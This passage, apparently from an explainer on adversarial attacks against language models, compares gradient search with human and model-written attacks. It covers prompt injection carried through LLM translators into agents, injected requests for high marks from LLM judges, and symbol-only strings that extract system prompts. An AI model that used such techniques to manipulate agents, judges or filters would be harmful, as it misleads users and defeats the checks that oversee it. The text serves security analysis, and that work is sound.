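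Gradient attacks are still possible when an LLM translator replaces an NMT system. An attacker who has the model's weights can combine the two methods, as in the agent study.

Willison considers the risk limited when an application has no private data and cannot take actions, and gives the pirate translation as an example. That may be too optimistic for translation, because a reader who does not know the source language has to trust the output. An instruction hidden on a web page could turn a warning into a reassurance without the reader noticing. In 2020, gradient-based edits could already make a translation system omit part of a message, but an injected instruction would also let the page's author choose what replaces it.

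A correct translation can also deliver a prompt injection. If an agent reads foreign-language emails through a translator, a translator that works correctly will render an injected instruction faithfully in English and pass it to the agent. Making the translator robust helps keep its translations accurate, but it doesn't protect the agent from the instructions they contain.

### What gradient search is still good for

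Gradient search is no longer the strongest general method of attack. Willison summarises the results of *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which broke 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to them. Gradient search was the least effective of the paper's automated methods, and human attackers beat every defence.

Unlike gradient search, people and language models can read a refusal and change their approach, and they can rewrite a whole paragraph at once instead of one token at a time. Their attacks are also ordinary text, so a gibberish filter will not catch them. Some of what gradient search finds is not new. Geiping and colleagues noticed that their optimised strings often switched language or imitated program code, and people had already used similar tricks in handwritten jailbreaks.

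Gradients are more useful against systems that do not follow instructions. An attacker cannot instruct Marian to leave out a sentence or Sentinel to give a low score, so they have to search for an input that has this effect. Black-box searches can also find such inputs, but gradients reduce the number of candidates to test. An LLM judge does follow instructions, so the attacker can instead put a request for a high mark in the text.

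A developer testing its own model has the weights, so it does not need the attack to transfer. The developer also learns more from the loss than from a written attack that fails. If an attack raises the probability of an unwanted reply from 0.001% to 5%, it still fails in most attempts, but the loss shows that the model is closer to giving that reply. A high loss is weaker evidence of safety, since a better search or a person might still find an input that works.

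Finally, gradient search can find inputs that nobody would think of writing. Geiping and colleagues restricted the search to particular kinds of token to see how much an attack depends on readable language. Strings made only of symbols and punctuation, which contain no words for a filter to flag, scored 80% at extracting system prompts from Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 69% and 73% for two strings that could also use letters.
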